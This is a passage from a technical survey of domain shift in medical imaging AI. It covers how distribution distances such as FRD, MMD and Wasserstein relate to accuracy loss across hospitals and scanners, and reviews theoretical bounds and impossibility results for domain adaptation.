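$$d_F^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\big]$$

The best-known form of the Fréchet distance, the Fréchet Inception Distance, uses about 2,000 features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, so each covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries to estimate. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result becomes stable only with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 images.

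Konz and colleagues instead use radiomic features, which are handcrafted statistics of brightness and texture, such as how often two grey levels occur side by side. They calculate 464 of these per image, using both the original image and filtered versions that separate coarse from fine detail. FRD is the logarithm of the Fréchet distance between two sets of these features. In their tests it stayed stable with as few as 10 images, probably because a few features dominate it. The method scales each feature by its spread in the first set, so swapping the two sets generally changes the result. Konz and colleagues add that an FRD value is meaningful only when compared with others that use the same reference set. A hospital therefore can't adopt a universal rule such as "below 5 is safe".

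Simpler comparisons start from histograms of intensity or of handcrafted features. With the shares of scans in each bin written as $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q) = \sum_i P(i)\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one hospital's histogram to another's is infinite if the first has scans in a bin where the second has none. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each histogram with the average of the two. Central moment discrepancy (CMD) adds up the differences between the two hospitals' means, variances and higher moments, usually up to the fifth.

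Comparing images by intensity works better for CT than for MRI, because CT brightness has a fixed physical scale and ordinary MRI brightness does not. Two MRI histograms can differ just because the scanners scale their output differently. Elyasi and colleagues cite a multi-centre MRI analysis by Kushol and colleagues in which intensity variance, intensity range and frequency content were among the most useful features for telling scanners apart. Whether such differences reduce accuracy depends on how the network rescales its input.

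### How the choice of features changes the answer

Raw voxels are usually a poor basis for any of these formulas. If a patient lies two centimetres further along the scanner bed, nearly every voxel changes but the diagnosis stays the same. The survey *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) recommends comparing features rather than raw pixel values. These features can be handcrafted or taken from either a general encoder or the task network itself.

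Konz and colleagues compared the first two kinds on slices from MRI and CT volumes. They calculated the distance between each slice's features and the average features of familiar slices, then measured how well this distance separated familiar from unfamiliar slices. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. RadImageNet is a large collection of medical images, so features learned from it might be expected to work best here. The last two columns show the Dice score of a segmentation network trained on the familiar kind of image.

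| Familiar → unfamiliar images (task) | AUC, ImageNet features | AUC, RadImageNet features | AUC, radiomic features | Dice, familiar | Dice, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, GE → Siemens scanner (dense tissue) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.696 | 0.446 |
| Brain MRI, T2 → T1 sequence (tumour) | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.442 | 0.005 |
| Lumbar spine, CT → MRI (bone) | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.949 | 0.007 |
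| Abdomen, MRI → CT (liver) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.864 | 0.062 |

The breast MRI result is the most worrying for a hospital because neither set of learned features placed Siemens slices farther from the GE average than other GE slices, yet the network's Dice score fell by 0.25 on the Siemens slices. Radiomic features separated the two scanners perfectly. For the brain images, ImageNet features gave the best separation of the three feature sets and radiomic features reached an AUC of only 0.76, although segmentation failed almost completely. Ranking the two shifts by radiomic AUC would therefore have wrongly predicted a smaller loss of accuracy on the brain images.

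A distance computed with a general encoder or a handcrafted list of features is the same whichever network will process the images. Stacke and colleagues trained small networks to find tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes from one type of scanner. Without special measures, one network scored 88.0% on that scanner and 51.2% on another. When they varied the colours at random during training, the same design scored 87.2% and 80.2%. The two scanners' images were the same in both tests, so a distance computed from the images alone would have predicted the same drop in score for both networks, but the representation shift was much smaller for the network trained with varied colours.

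Something similar happens in brain imaging. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviews networks trained on synthetic images whose contrast varies far beyond what scanners produce. One such network outlines adult brain structures in CT and several kinds of MRI, with a Dice score on average only 0.3 points out of 100 below that of the best method for each dataset. This task is easier than outlining tumours, so the result is only loosely comparable with those in the table, but it shows that not every network fails when the images switch between T1 and T2.

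Features from the task network are therefore probably the most relevant, but for volumes they need heavy compression. A 3D U-Net that halves each side of a 128 × 128 × 128 patch five times reduces it to 4 × 4 × 4 positions, and averaging over those 64 positions leaves one number per channel. Averaging again over the 45 or more patches of a whole-body CT gives one list of numbers per patient. A lesion of 1,000 voxels occupies only 0.05% of a single patch, so a scanner that blurs small lesions might leave these averages almost unchanged.

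Here too the sample size is the number of patients: the roughly 17,000 slices in the breast MRI experiment came from only 100.

### A large distance without harm and a small one with it

Suppose 100 features describe each scan, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1 at the source hospital, and the network uses only the first. Half the source scans are healthy and have a first feature of −1, and the other half are diseased and have a first feature of +1. The correct label is "diseased" whenever this feature exceeds −0.8. Training happened to put the network's boundary at 0, which classifies every source scan correctly.

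At hospital A, the first feature stays the same and the other 99 each rise by 1. The average Wasserstein distance per feature is 0.99, and accuracy remains 100%. At hospital B, only the first feature changes, falling by 1.5 in every scan. The average distance is 0.015, one sixty-sixth of the distance for hospital A. But the first feature is now −0.5 in diseased scans, below the network's boundary, so the network misses every case and its accuracy drops to 50%. Both changes are covariate shifts, since the rule for the correct label stays the same.

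The proxy A-distance would not help, because if the features vary independently, a good classifier can separate either hospital from the source almost perfectly, and both get a value near 2. Measuring distance on only the feature the network depends on restores the right order, with 0 for A and 1.5 for B. At another hospital, C, the disease looks more distinct, with healthy scans at −2.5 and diseased ones at +2.5. C is also 1.5 away from the source, but the network classifies all its scans correctly. Even on the right feature, the distance measures the size of a change but not whether it moves scans towards the wrong side of the boundary.

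### Two pathology sites

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a pair of hospitals much like B and C. They used PathGen-CLIP to tell tumour from normal tissue in small image patches, leaving its weights unchanged. This network classifies a microscope image by comparing it with written descriptions. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied 33,560 reference patches. Two more hospitals, each with a different scanner, supplied 34,904 and 85,054 patches.

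Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each new hospital and measured their distance from the reference set in four ways. They divided each result by the typical value for batches drawn from the reference set. MMD and Wasserstein distance were about 25 times this baseline at both hospitals, and the AUC of a classifier trained to separate old from new images was about twice the baseline. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far images lie from the reference average in units of the reference spread, was about 130 times the baseline at the first new hospital and 270 times at the second.

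At the first hospital, the network's AUC fell by about 0.25. At the second, whose images were twice as far away by the Mahalanobis measure, it rose by about 0.03 to 0.06. All four distances showed that the images had changed, but none distinguished the harmful change from the harmless one. Changes in the network's confidence matched the losses in AUC, and Guan and Zhou recommend monitoring both distance and confidence.

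The 20 batches are repeated samples from the same two hospitals, so they provide only two examples of domain shift, not forty. Multiples such as "25 times" also partly reflect the choice of 5,000 patches, because larger batches would reduce the baseline for distances such as MMD and leave the gap between hospitals about the same. The counterexample still holds, since it requires only one hospital whose images are distant by these measures but do not reduce accuracy.

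### Six echocardiography datasets

Elyasi and colleagues asked whether distance predicts lost accuracy across a larger set of transfers. The task was to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in single ultrasound frames. The six datasets (Unity, Consensus, CAMUS, EchoNet-Dynamic, EchoNet-Pediatric and HMC-QU) ranged from 200 to 20,060 images. Consensus had no training images, so they trained a separate U-Net on each of the other five datasets and tested each network on all six.

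Six datasets form 15 pairs. Each pair's score is the average of the Dice scores for the two directions of transfer, or the Dice score for the one available direction if the pair includes Consensus. The study compared this score with five distances: MMD², CMD, JS divergence, KL divergence, and the feature-averaged Wasserstein distance. Each distance was calculated on eight sets of features, of which six were handcrafted, one came from an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct the images, and one came from the segmentation network.

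No distance measure was best in every setting. For handcrafted features, MMD² had the strongest association with Dice on the original images, and CMD had the strongest after intensity standardisation. On the segmentation network's features, CMD was useless, and the Wasserstein distance had the strongest association in the study, with a correlation of −0.940. A straight line fitted to 14 of the 15 pairs predicted the Dice score of the remaining pair with an average error of 0.027.

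Those figures depend heavily on CAMUS, a dataset from a single centre with one scanner model, which supplied the five pairs with the lowest Dice scores. The table shows the results without it. Predictive $R^2$ measures how well the fit predicts the pair left out of it, where 1 is a perfect prediction and a negative value is worse than always predicting the mean.

| Features and distance | Correlation, all 15 pairs | Correlation, without CAMUS | Predictive $R^2$, all 15 pairs | Predictive $R^2$, without CAMUS |
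|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network, Wasserstein | −0.940 | −0.765 | 0.852 | 0.371 |
| Autoencoder, Wasserstein | −0.830 | −0.531 | 0.590 | −0.156 |
| Handcrafted, whole image, standardised, CMD | −0.852 | −0.001 | 0.640 | −0.637 |

Part of the decline is expected, because removing CAMUS nearly halves the spread of Dice scores and leaves less variation to predict. Still, the handcrafted measure went from a correlation of −0.852 to none. Only the segmentation network's features kept a useful association among the remaining five datasets. Elyasi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, partly because the 15 pairs share datasets and so are not independent.

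Averaging the two directions of transfer also hides the difference between them. A network trained on CAMUS scored 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.789 on CAMUS. Symmetric distances such as MMD and Wasserstein are the same in both directions, so they can't account for this difference of 0.275, which probably arises because CAMUS covers a narrower range of images.

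A separate analysis used up to 143 quantities, including the performance of the source network and the position of the ventricle in the frame, to predict the loss on individual images. For pairs of datasets left out of the fit, $R^2$ was 0.61 and the average error was 0.08 on the Dice scale. Leaving out every transfer from one source dataset lowered the best $R^2$ to 0.48. These models may be good enough for the original purpose of warning a hospital of a risky transfer.

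Scanner manufacturer did not appear to be the main cause of the losses. GE images did not cluster together. Those in CAMUS stood apart, while those in Unity and Consensus mixed with Philips images from the same datasets. The CAMUS network, trained entirely on GE images, did slightly worse on Unity's GE images (0.577) than on Unity's Philips images (0.606). However, only three datasets recorded the manufacturer of each image, and the Unity and Consensus test sets contained just 16 and 2 GE images, so the study can't rule out a sizeable effect.

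Before the main experiments, each image was cropped to the fan-shaped area that the ultrasound probe covers and resized without distortion. This raised the Dice score from 0.296 to 0.777 for a network trained on HMC-QU and tested on EchoNet-Dynamic. Standardising brightness and contrast barely changed how easily a classifier could tell the datasets apart. CT and MRI have no fan-shaped field, but hospitals differ in how much of the body they include in a scan, so a similar correction could be worth trying before interpreting a large distance between datasets.

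### Correlation and a proved limit

A correlation between a distance and performance does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, because it describes only the transfers that researchers tested. Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner*, also report a strong correlation across tissue stains, and they suggest that the distance could help to infer a network's average performance on unlabelled images. Konz and colleagues' average correlation of −0.43 between FRD and task performance is even less relevant to the hospital's question, because it compares six image-translation methods rather than hospitals.

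A distance that limits the loss would satisfy an inequality of this kind:

$$R_T(h) - R_S(h) \;\le\; g\big(d(S,T)\big) \quad\text{for every } T \in Q$$

Here $g$ is a function, fixed beforehand, that never decreases as the distance grows. Hospital B had an average distance of 0.015 and a loss of 0.5, so if $Q$ includes hospital B, $g$ must be at least 0.5 at 0.015 and at every larger distance. The inequality would then permit a loss of 0.5 at almost any real hospital. A high correlation wouldn't change that, because correlation reflects the typical pair and the limit has to hold for every pair.

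A weaker alternative is a statistical guarantee, which allows a small chance of error. Suppose someone fixes a prediction rule in advance and records its errors on 15 independent transfers. If the next transfer is a random draw from the same population, its error has at most a 1 in 16 chance of exceeding the largest of those errors. Lowering that limit to 1 in 20 takes 19 independent transfers, or 38 datasets if no two transfers share one. Six datasets provide only three non-overlapping pairs. The new hospital would also have to be a random draw from the same population of hospitals, which is itself an assumption about domain shift.

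A proof for a particular hospital needs an assumption that excludes hospital B or assigns it a large distance. The assumption could limit how quickly the loss changes as the features change, or it could define the distance by the disagreements between classifiers of the kind in use. Theorems of both types exist, and they also need an assumption about the labels, because these distances don't depend on the labels.

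## Bounds that carry accuracy from one hospital to another

Every such theorem needs an assumption about the labels. Suppose two possible target hospitals receive the same distribution of scans, but their radiologists give opposite yes-or-no answers on a share $q$ of them. A developer with labelled source scans and unlabelled target scans has the same data in both cases, so any method must return the same network and the same floor. On each disputed scan, the network is wrong at one of the two hospitals, so the two error rates add up to at least $q$, and the larger is at least $q/2$. If the radiologists differ on 20% of scans, no method can guarantee a floor above 0.9 at both hospitals. If they differ on every scan, the limit is 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing.

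The covariate shift assumption rules out this case by requiring an image to have the same correct label in both domains, but this requirement restricts only images that can occur in both.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) reduces the problem to points on a line. Source points sit at odd multiples of a small step and are all labelled 0. Target points sit at the even multiples in between and are labelled either all 0 or all 1. No point belongs to both domains, so covariate shift holds in either case. The classifiers are thresholds, which give one label to everything below a cut-off and the other to everything above it. The domains are only about one step apart under a distance that depends on where two thresholds can disagree, yet the source labels give no information about the target labels.

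From this example they prove that covariate shift and a small distance are not enough. However many source and target scans a method uses, some labelling satisfies both conditions but gives the method a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The theorem covers any class of classifiers whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible images. They prove the same result for the case where covariate shift holds and one classifier does well on both domains, but the distance is large. This second theorem applies to classes that, on some part of the image space, contain more than two nested "diseased" regions, as thresholds do. A small distance and a good joint classifier are enough together, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing.

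CT and MRI volumes share the main feature of the odd and even points, since noise alone keeps any two scans from agreeing in every voxel. Ben-David and colleagues observe that when possible images far outnumber the sampled ones, the same image is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples, and any labelling is then consistent with covariate shift.

### How many scans a method would need

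Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, examined what happens when the domains do overlap. The slides of Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, give the exact conditions. Every target image must be at least half as likely at the source as at the target, so the density ratio never exceeds 2. The developer also knows a very simple class of classifiers, with a VC dimension of 1, that contains a perfect one for the target. Even so, for some such class over $|X|$ possible images, no method can guarantee a target error of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ (for $\varepsilon+\delta<1/2$) if the labelled source scans and unlabelled target scans together number fewer than

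$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) describe the proof in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*. It splits the images into two equal halves that follow no pattern. Source images are labelled 0 in one half and 1 in the other. The target contains images from only one half, and the task is to find out which. A single labelled target scan would settle this, but an unlabelled one helps only if it also appears among the labelled source images. As in the birthday problem, such a match becomes likely only when the number of images approaches $\sqrt{|X|}$. For the patch in the running example, that number would have more than 315,000 digits even if each voxel could only be black or white.

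Pagnoni and colleagues object that this is a hard special case, because nobody could learn labels without a pattern even if there were no shift. They prove that any class learnable without a shift remains learnable under covariate shift, with only a polynomial increase in training samples, provided that the density ratio has an upper limit $\beta$. One inequality explains why such a limit helps:

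$$R_T(h) \le \beta\, R_S(h)$$

Ben-David points out that this bound becomes meaningless when the source error cannot get close to zero. With $\beta = 11$, a target accuracy of 90% requires a source error below about 0.9%, which disagreement among radiologists may prevent.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider worst-case analysis too pessimistic. They place a probability distribution over combinations of source, target and labelling rule, and average the target error over it, so that rare hard cases count for little. The best method then gives each target scan its most probable label, and the uncertainty remaining in those labels sets a lower limit on the error of any method. This may well describe typical difficulty better. But a guarantee would require a justification for the chosen distribution over hospitals, and even with a low average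 error, the network could still fail at a particular hospital.

### The classical bound and λ

Many bounds for this problem descend from the one associated with Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers, such as all those that one architecture can represent, it has four terms:

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + c_m + d_{\mathcal H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

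The first is the error on $m$ labelled source scans, and $c_m$ is a margin for sampling error. The other two are

$$d_{\mathcal H}(S,T) = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr\nolimits_T[h\neq h'] - \Pr\nolimits_S[h\neq h']\big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R_S(h)+R_T(h)\big]$$

The distance is the largest change between hospitals in how often two classifiers disagree. The term $\lambda$ is the joint error of the best single classifier.

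To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best classifier. On a target scan, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Moving from target to source changes their rate of disagreement by at most $d_{\mathcal H}$. On a source scan, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its true source error plus $d_{\mathcal H}$ plus $\lambda$, the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on the two domains.

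The sampling margin is the easiest term to improve. The usual version relies on VC dimension, but the inequality holds for any fixed $h$ in the class, so a developer can use held-out source patients instead.

The distance is harder to deal with. A class of large networks probably contains one that labels every scan healthy and another that labels a scan diseased only if it looks like it came from the target hospital. If the second network identifies the hospital with a 3% error rate, the distance is at least 0.94, and the bound permits almost any target error. An approximate search for the worst pair of networks does not give a valid bound either because, as Breitholtz and Johansson point out, it gives a lower limit on the distance and the theorem needs an upper one.

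Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without target labels, because it depends on the target error of every candidate classifier. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical scans, suppose the source is the same as one hospital and the class contains a perfect classifier for it. Then $\lambda$ is 0 when that hospital is the target and at least $q$ when the other one is, even though the unlabelled scans are the same in both cases. Breitholtz and Johansson add that proving an upper limit on $\lambda$ amounts to solving the original problem.

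Wang and Mao (2022) note in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that a rich enough class of classifiers may bring $\lambda$ to zero. For a large network, this would mean that some setting of its weights works at both hospitals. However, a richer class also contains more pairs of classifiers, so the distance cannot shrink and may grow. And no class brings $\lambda$ to zero if the hospitals label the same images differently, as in the example of the tumour rim.

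Outlines raise a further difficulty because the proof needs a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two outlines never exceeds the sum of their losses against a third. The loss 1 − Dice does not satisfy it. Two outlines that each contain a different single voxel have a loss of 1 against each other, but each has a loss of only 1/3 against the outline that contains both voxels, for a sum of 2/3. The loss 1 − intersection over union does satisfy it, and since intersection over union never exceeds Dice, a floor on it is also a floor on Dice.

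Many training methods are designed to shrink the distance by learning features whose distributions are similar at both hospitals, but this can increase $\lambda$. Suppose half the scans at each hospital show disease, and the learned features give diseased target scans the same values as healthy source scans, and healthy target scans the same values as diseased source scans. The feature distributions then match exactly, but a classifier with no errors at the source misclassifies every target scan, and $\lambda$ for classifiers that use these features is 1.

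### Weighting source scans by the density ratio

Covariate shift and overlap together allow a bound without $\lambda$. Let $w(x) = T(x)/S(x)$ be the density ratio, which is how much more likely an image is at the target than at the source. Then

$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\big[\,w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,\big]$$

Weighting each source error in this way is called importance weighting. Suppose 90% of source scans have thin slices and 10% have thick ones, while the target has 20% thin and 80% thick. The weights are 0.22 for thin slices and 8 for thick ones. If the network is wrong on 5% of thin-slice scans and 20% of thick-slice scans at either hospital, its source error is 6.5%. The weighted source error is 17%, which equals the error at the target.

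The estimate is less precise than an ordinary test, because a few patients carry most of the weight. A single weighted loss can now reach 8, so the Hoeffding margin for 600 patients grows from 0.05 to 0.40. The variance of the weights gives a less pessimistic measure of this loss of precision. It equals the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(T\Vert S) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)^2\big] - 1$$

As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted patients give as precise an estimate as $n/(1+\chi^2)$ unweighted ones. In the slice example, $\chi^2$ is 5.4, so the 600 patients are equivalent to about 93 unweighted ones.

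The result also depends completely on the assumption of covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same source data and the same unlabelled target data. In the first, training on re-weighted data reduces the target error from 1 to nearly 0. The second reverses the target labels, and re-weighting raises the error from 0 to nearly 1. A weighted error estimate for the re-weighted classifier would be close to 0 in both tasks.

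### Bounds computed on chest X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 published bounds for a target without labels. None of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. Twenty-two of the bounds include a term that nobody can estimate from the available data, usually $\lambda$ or a similar term. The other three have no such term when covariate shift and overlap hold. One of these adds a distance from the same family as MMD, and the other two multiply source terms by a measure of the density ratio.

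Two of the three still relied on measures of richness that nobody can calculate for a neural network. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore rebuilt them with the PAC-Bayes method. For a prior $P$ and a posterior $Q$ over weights, their importance-weighted version is

$$R_T(Q) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\hat R^{\,w}_S(Q) + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,m}$$

where $\hat R^{\,w}_S$ is the weighted source error, $\beta$ is the largest density ratio, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand. The largest ratio multiplies the entire sampling term, so a domain shift amplifies any looseness that the bound already had.

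The multiplicative bound makes better use of unlabelled target scans. If two networks drawn from the posterior disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong. The average error is therefore half the rate of disagreement plus the rate at which both are wrong. Disagreement can be measured on unlabelled target scans, so only the rate of joint mistakes has to be estimated on source data and multiplied by $\beta$. An additive bound also uses disagreement, but it includes the change in the rate of joint mistakes between the domains. Breitholtz and Johansson used target labels to calculate that term for comparison.

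The medical test used two collections of chest X-rays. The source combined CheXpert with 20% of ChestX-ray14, about 246,000 images in total, and the target was the remaining 89,696 images from ChestX-ray14. The task was to separate images labelled "no finding" from all others. Most experiments used images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The maximum density ratio was about 11, and the weights were treated as perfectly known. A similar test on handwritten digits used three networks, ranging from the small LeNet-5 to a version of ResNet-50.

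Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. With them, some became informative.

| Bound | Treatment of the shift | What it still requires | Result with data-dependent priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | Weights each source error | The density ratio | Tightest without target labels |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies joint source mistakes by $\beta$ | The largest density ratio | Generally looser |
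| MMD | Adds the MMD between the images | A loss that varies smoothly enough with the image | The image distance dominated early in training |
| Additive | Adds the change in disagreement | Target labels | Tightest overall |

The experiment shows that a neural network can have an informative bound under domain shift, but its design was very favourable. All target images come from ChestX-ray14, which supplied only about 9% of the source images, so the ratio is 11. If every CheXpert image can be told apart from those in ChestX-ray14, all CheXpert images have a weight of 0. The weighted source error is then the error on about 22,400 labelled images from the target's own collection. A hospital with that many labelled scans could run an ordinary test on them instead.

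The amount of data also mattered. With 30% of the source data used for the prior, about 172,000 images remained for the bound, so multiplying the sampling term by 11 did little harm if the weights had barely moved. With only 150 labelled volumes, $\beta = 11$, a weighted error of 0.10 and a KL term of zero, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives an upper limit on the error of about 0.62 at 95% confidence. Accuracy could then be as low as 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

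Breitholtz and Johansson also tried larger X-rays with ResNet-50, with one run per size. The target error seemed to fall as the images grew, but the bound did not consistently fall with it. They warn that small errors in the estimated weights could have large effects. The patch in our running example has 2,048 times as many inputs as their 32 × 32 images.

Later papers do not seem to include comparable calculations for CT or MRI volumes. A more recent approach, disagreement discrepancy, does produce numbers for deep networks, but it belongs with methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled target scans.

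### The density ratio for two million voxels

Suppose the voxels in the running patch are independent and normally distributed at the source, with a standard deviation of 1, and the target scanner raises every mean by $\mu = 0.01$. If one standard deviation is 20 Hounsfield units, the scale of CT brightness, this shift is 0.2 units. That is smaller than the whole-unit steps in which CT files usually store brightness. For $d = 2{,}097{,}152$ voxels,

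$$\chi^2(T\Vert S) = e^{d\mu^2} - 1 = e^{209.7} - 1 \approx 10^{91}$$

Each voxel multiplies $1+\chi^2$ by only 1.0001, but there are two million of them. By the rule of thumb, a developer would need about $10^{91}$ source patients to get as much information as one target patient provides.

Overlap holds in the strict sense, since every image possible at one hospital is possible at the other, but the weights are unusable. The logarithm of a source scan's weight has a mean of −105 and a standard deviation of 14.5, so a typical weight is below $10^{-45}$. Fewer than one source scan in four trillion has a weight above 1. For any realistic sample, the weighted error would be practically zero regardless of the network's accuracy. The largest ratio $\beta$ is infinite, which makes the importance-weighted PAC-Bayes bound vacuous.

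Replacing the density ratio with the KL divergence helps, though not enough. For losses between 0 and 1, Wang and Mao prove that

$$\big|R_T(h) - R_S(h)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(T_x\Vert S_x) + \mathrm{KL}(T_{y|x}\Vert S_{y|x})\big]}$$

The second KL term measures the change in labels for a given image and is zero under covariate shift. The first term is 104.9 in the example, which gives a margin of 7.2 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. A margin of 0.05 would require a shift below 0.00007 standard deviations.

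Voxels in real scans are correlated, which can greatly weaken this result. For a vector of voxel shifts $\boldsymbol\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to both hospitals, the exponent $d\mu^2$ becomes $\boldsymbol\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\mu$. The table shows how this exponent varies with the kind of correlation and the kind of shift.

| Voxels in the source | Change at the target | Exponent | $\chi^2$ |
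|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Every mean rises by 0.01 | 209.7 | $10^{91}$ |
| Identical within 2 × 2 × 2 blocks | Every mean rises by 0.01 | 26.2 | $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Identical within 8 × 8 × 8 blocks | Every mean rises by 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.01 | Every mean rises by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | Half the means rise by 0.01, half fall by 0.01 | 419.4 | $10^{182}$ |
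| Independent | Standard deviation rises by 1%, means stay the same | 423.7 | $10^{184}$ |

Correlation helps when the change resembles a difference already found among source patients, such as slightly brighter scans overall. It can weaken the bound when the new scanner adds a fine pattern that source scans rarely contain. Changes in noise and sharpness often add such patterns, so correlation would probably not make the bound useful for a new scanner.

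Compressing the scans to a few features lowers the ratio. With ten independent features that each shift by half a standard deviation, $\chi^2$ is 11.2, and 600 source patients give an effective sample size of about 49. But the assumptions must then hold for the features. If 10% of scans with the same ten feature values show disease at the source and 30% do at the target, importance weighting would keep the source rate of 10%, and the estimated accuracy could be wrong. Breitholtz and Johansson caution that covariate shift in the images does not guarantee covariate shift in learned features.

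One must also estimate the ratio, usually with a classifier that separates source from target scans. If the classifier separates them perfectly, it shows only that the ratio is extreme. Ben-David adds that learning the ratio may take unrealistically many target scans. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes poor coverage of the target by the source as typical of high-dimensional problems.

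### Smoothness and expansion

A different assumption could replace overlap, but a hospital would need to be able to judge whether it holds. Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that experts in the field could assess, that had a precise mathematical form, and that were enough for a guarantee. Their impression was that very few met all three requirements.

One candidate is that similar scans usually have the same label. Ben-David presents a guarantee of this type for a method that gives each target scan the label of the nearest source scan. With voxel values between 0 and 1, its expected error is at most

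$$2R_T^* + \varphi(L) + \frac{4L\sqrt d}{C}\, m^{-1/(d+1)}$$

Here $R_T^*$ is the lowest possible target error, and $C$ is the smallest ratio of source to target probability over a chosen family of regions. For yes-or-no labels, $\varphi(L)$ is the share of scans that have an opposite-label scan closer than $1/L$. For the running patch, the factor $m^{-1/(d+1)}$ stays above 0.9999 even with ten billion patients, so the last term can fall below 1 only if $1/L$ is at least about 5,800. But no two patches are more than about 1,450 apart, so with such an $L$ every patch has an opposite-label patch closer than $1/L$, and $\varphi(L)$ is 1. The bound is therefore vacuous for every $L$.

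A more promising approach is to assume that the network's loss changes slowly. Wang and Mao prove that if the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between labelled scans, the risks differ by at most $K$ times the Wasserstein distance. Raising each voxel by 0.01 moves a patch by 14.5 units, while two random patches in the independent-voxel model are about 2,048 units apart. For this shift, a margin of 0.05 requires $K \le 0.0035$. The loss could then go from 0 to 1 over 290 units, about a seventh of the distance between two random patches. The zero-one loss violates this condition because it jumps at the decision boundary, so the developer would need a smoother loss and a proof of its smoothness. The hospital would also need an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance for whole scans, which cannot be obtained from samples in so many dimensions.

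Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replace overlap with an assumption about the target scans themselves. They call two scans neighbours if slightly altered versions of them can coincide. The alterations include data augmentations, such as changes in contrast, followed by a small change in voxel values. For a class $i$, such as all diseased scans, with distribution $P_i$, the expansion assumption is

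$$P_i\big(\mathcal N(V)\big) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\} \quad\text{for every set } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a$$

where $\mathcal N(V)$ contains all neighbours of scans in $V$, and $c$ is greater than 1. A small group of scans must therefore have a noticeably larger group of neighbours in the same class. A separation assumption adds that few neighbours belong to different classes.

A source network first assigns provisional labels to unlabelled target scans. A new network then learns to match those labels and to give neighbouring scans the same answer. Suppose the source network misses 10% of diseased scans and $c = 3$. The neighbours of the missed scans then make up at least 30% of the class, so the source network must have labelled neighbours amounting to at least 20% of the class correctly. Requiring consistent answers can spread those correct labels to the missed scans. Wei and colleagues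 prove that this works for deep networks. They also prove that, when the network separates the classes by a wide margin, the number of unlabelled scans needed can grow polynomially with the dimension, rather than exponentially as in earlier nearest-neighbour theories.

However, the assumption is partly circular as a basis for guaranteeing minimum accuracy, because the target hospital would need to know that the source network already works fairly well there. Expansion applies only to sets that hold at most a share $a$ of a class, so the source network's mistakes in each class must not exceed that share at the target. This condition fails at hospital B in the previous section, where the network misses every diseased scan and there are no correctly labelled neighbours from which to correct the errors.

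Expansion is also difficult to test on real scans because it is a property of the whole distribution. Wei and colleagues do not expect it to hold within a finite training set, where examples lie too far apart to be neighbours. They tested it on photographs generated by BigGAN, which can produce as many intermediate pictures as needed. They found correctly classified neighbours for misclassified pictures by searching everything the generator could produce, but the nearest pictures in a sample of 100,000 were much farther away. To run the same test, a hospital would need a generator that faithfully reproduced its patients' scans, and proving that it did would raise the same kind of problem.

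The theory suits diagnoses better than outlines. If a tumour grows by one voxel, the correct outline changes but the scan barely does, so treating each outline as a class would violate the separation assumption almost everywhere. Applying the theory to each voxel separately would guarantee voxel accuracy but not overlap with the correct outline.

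## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled target scans

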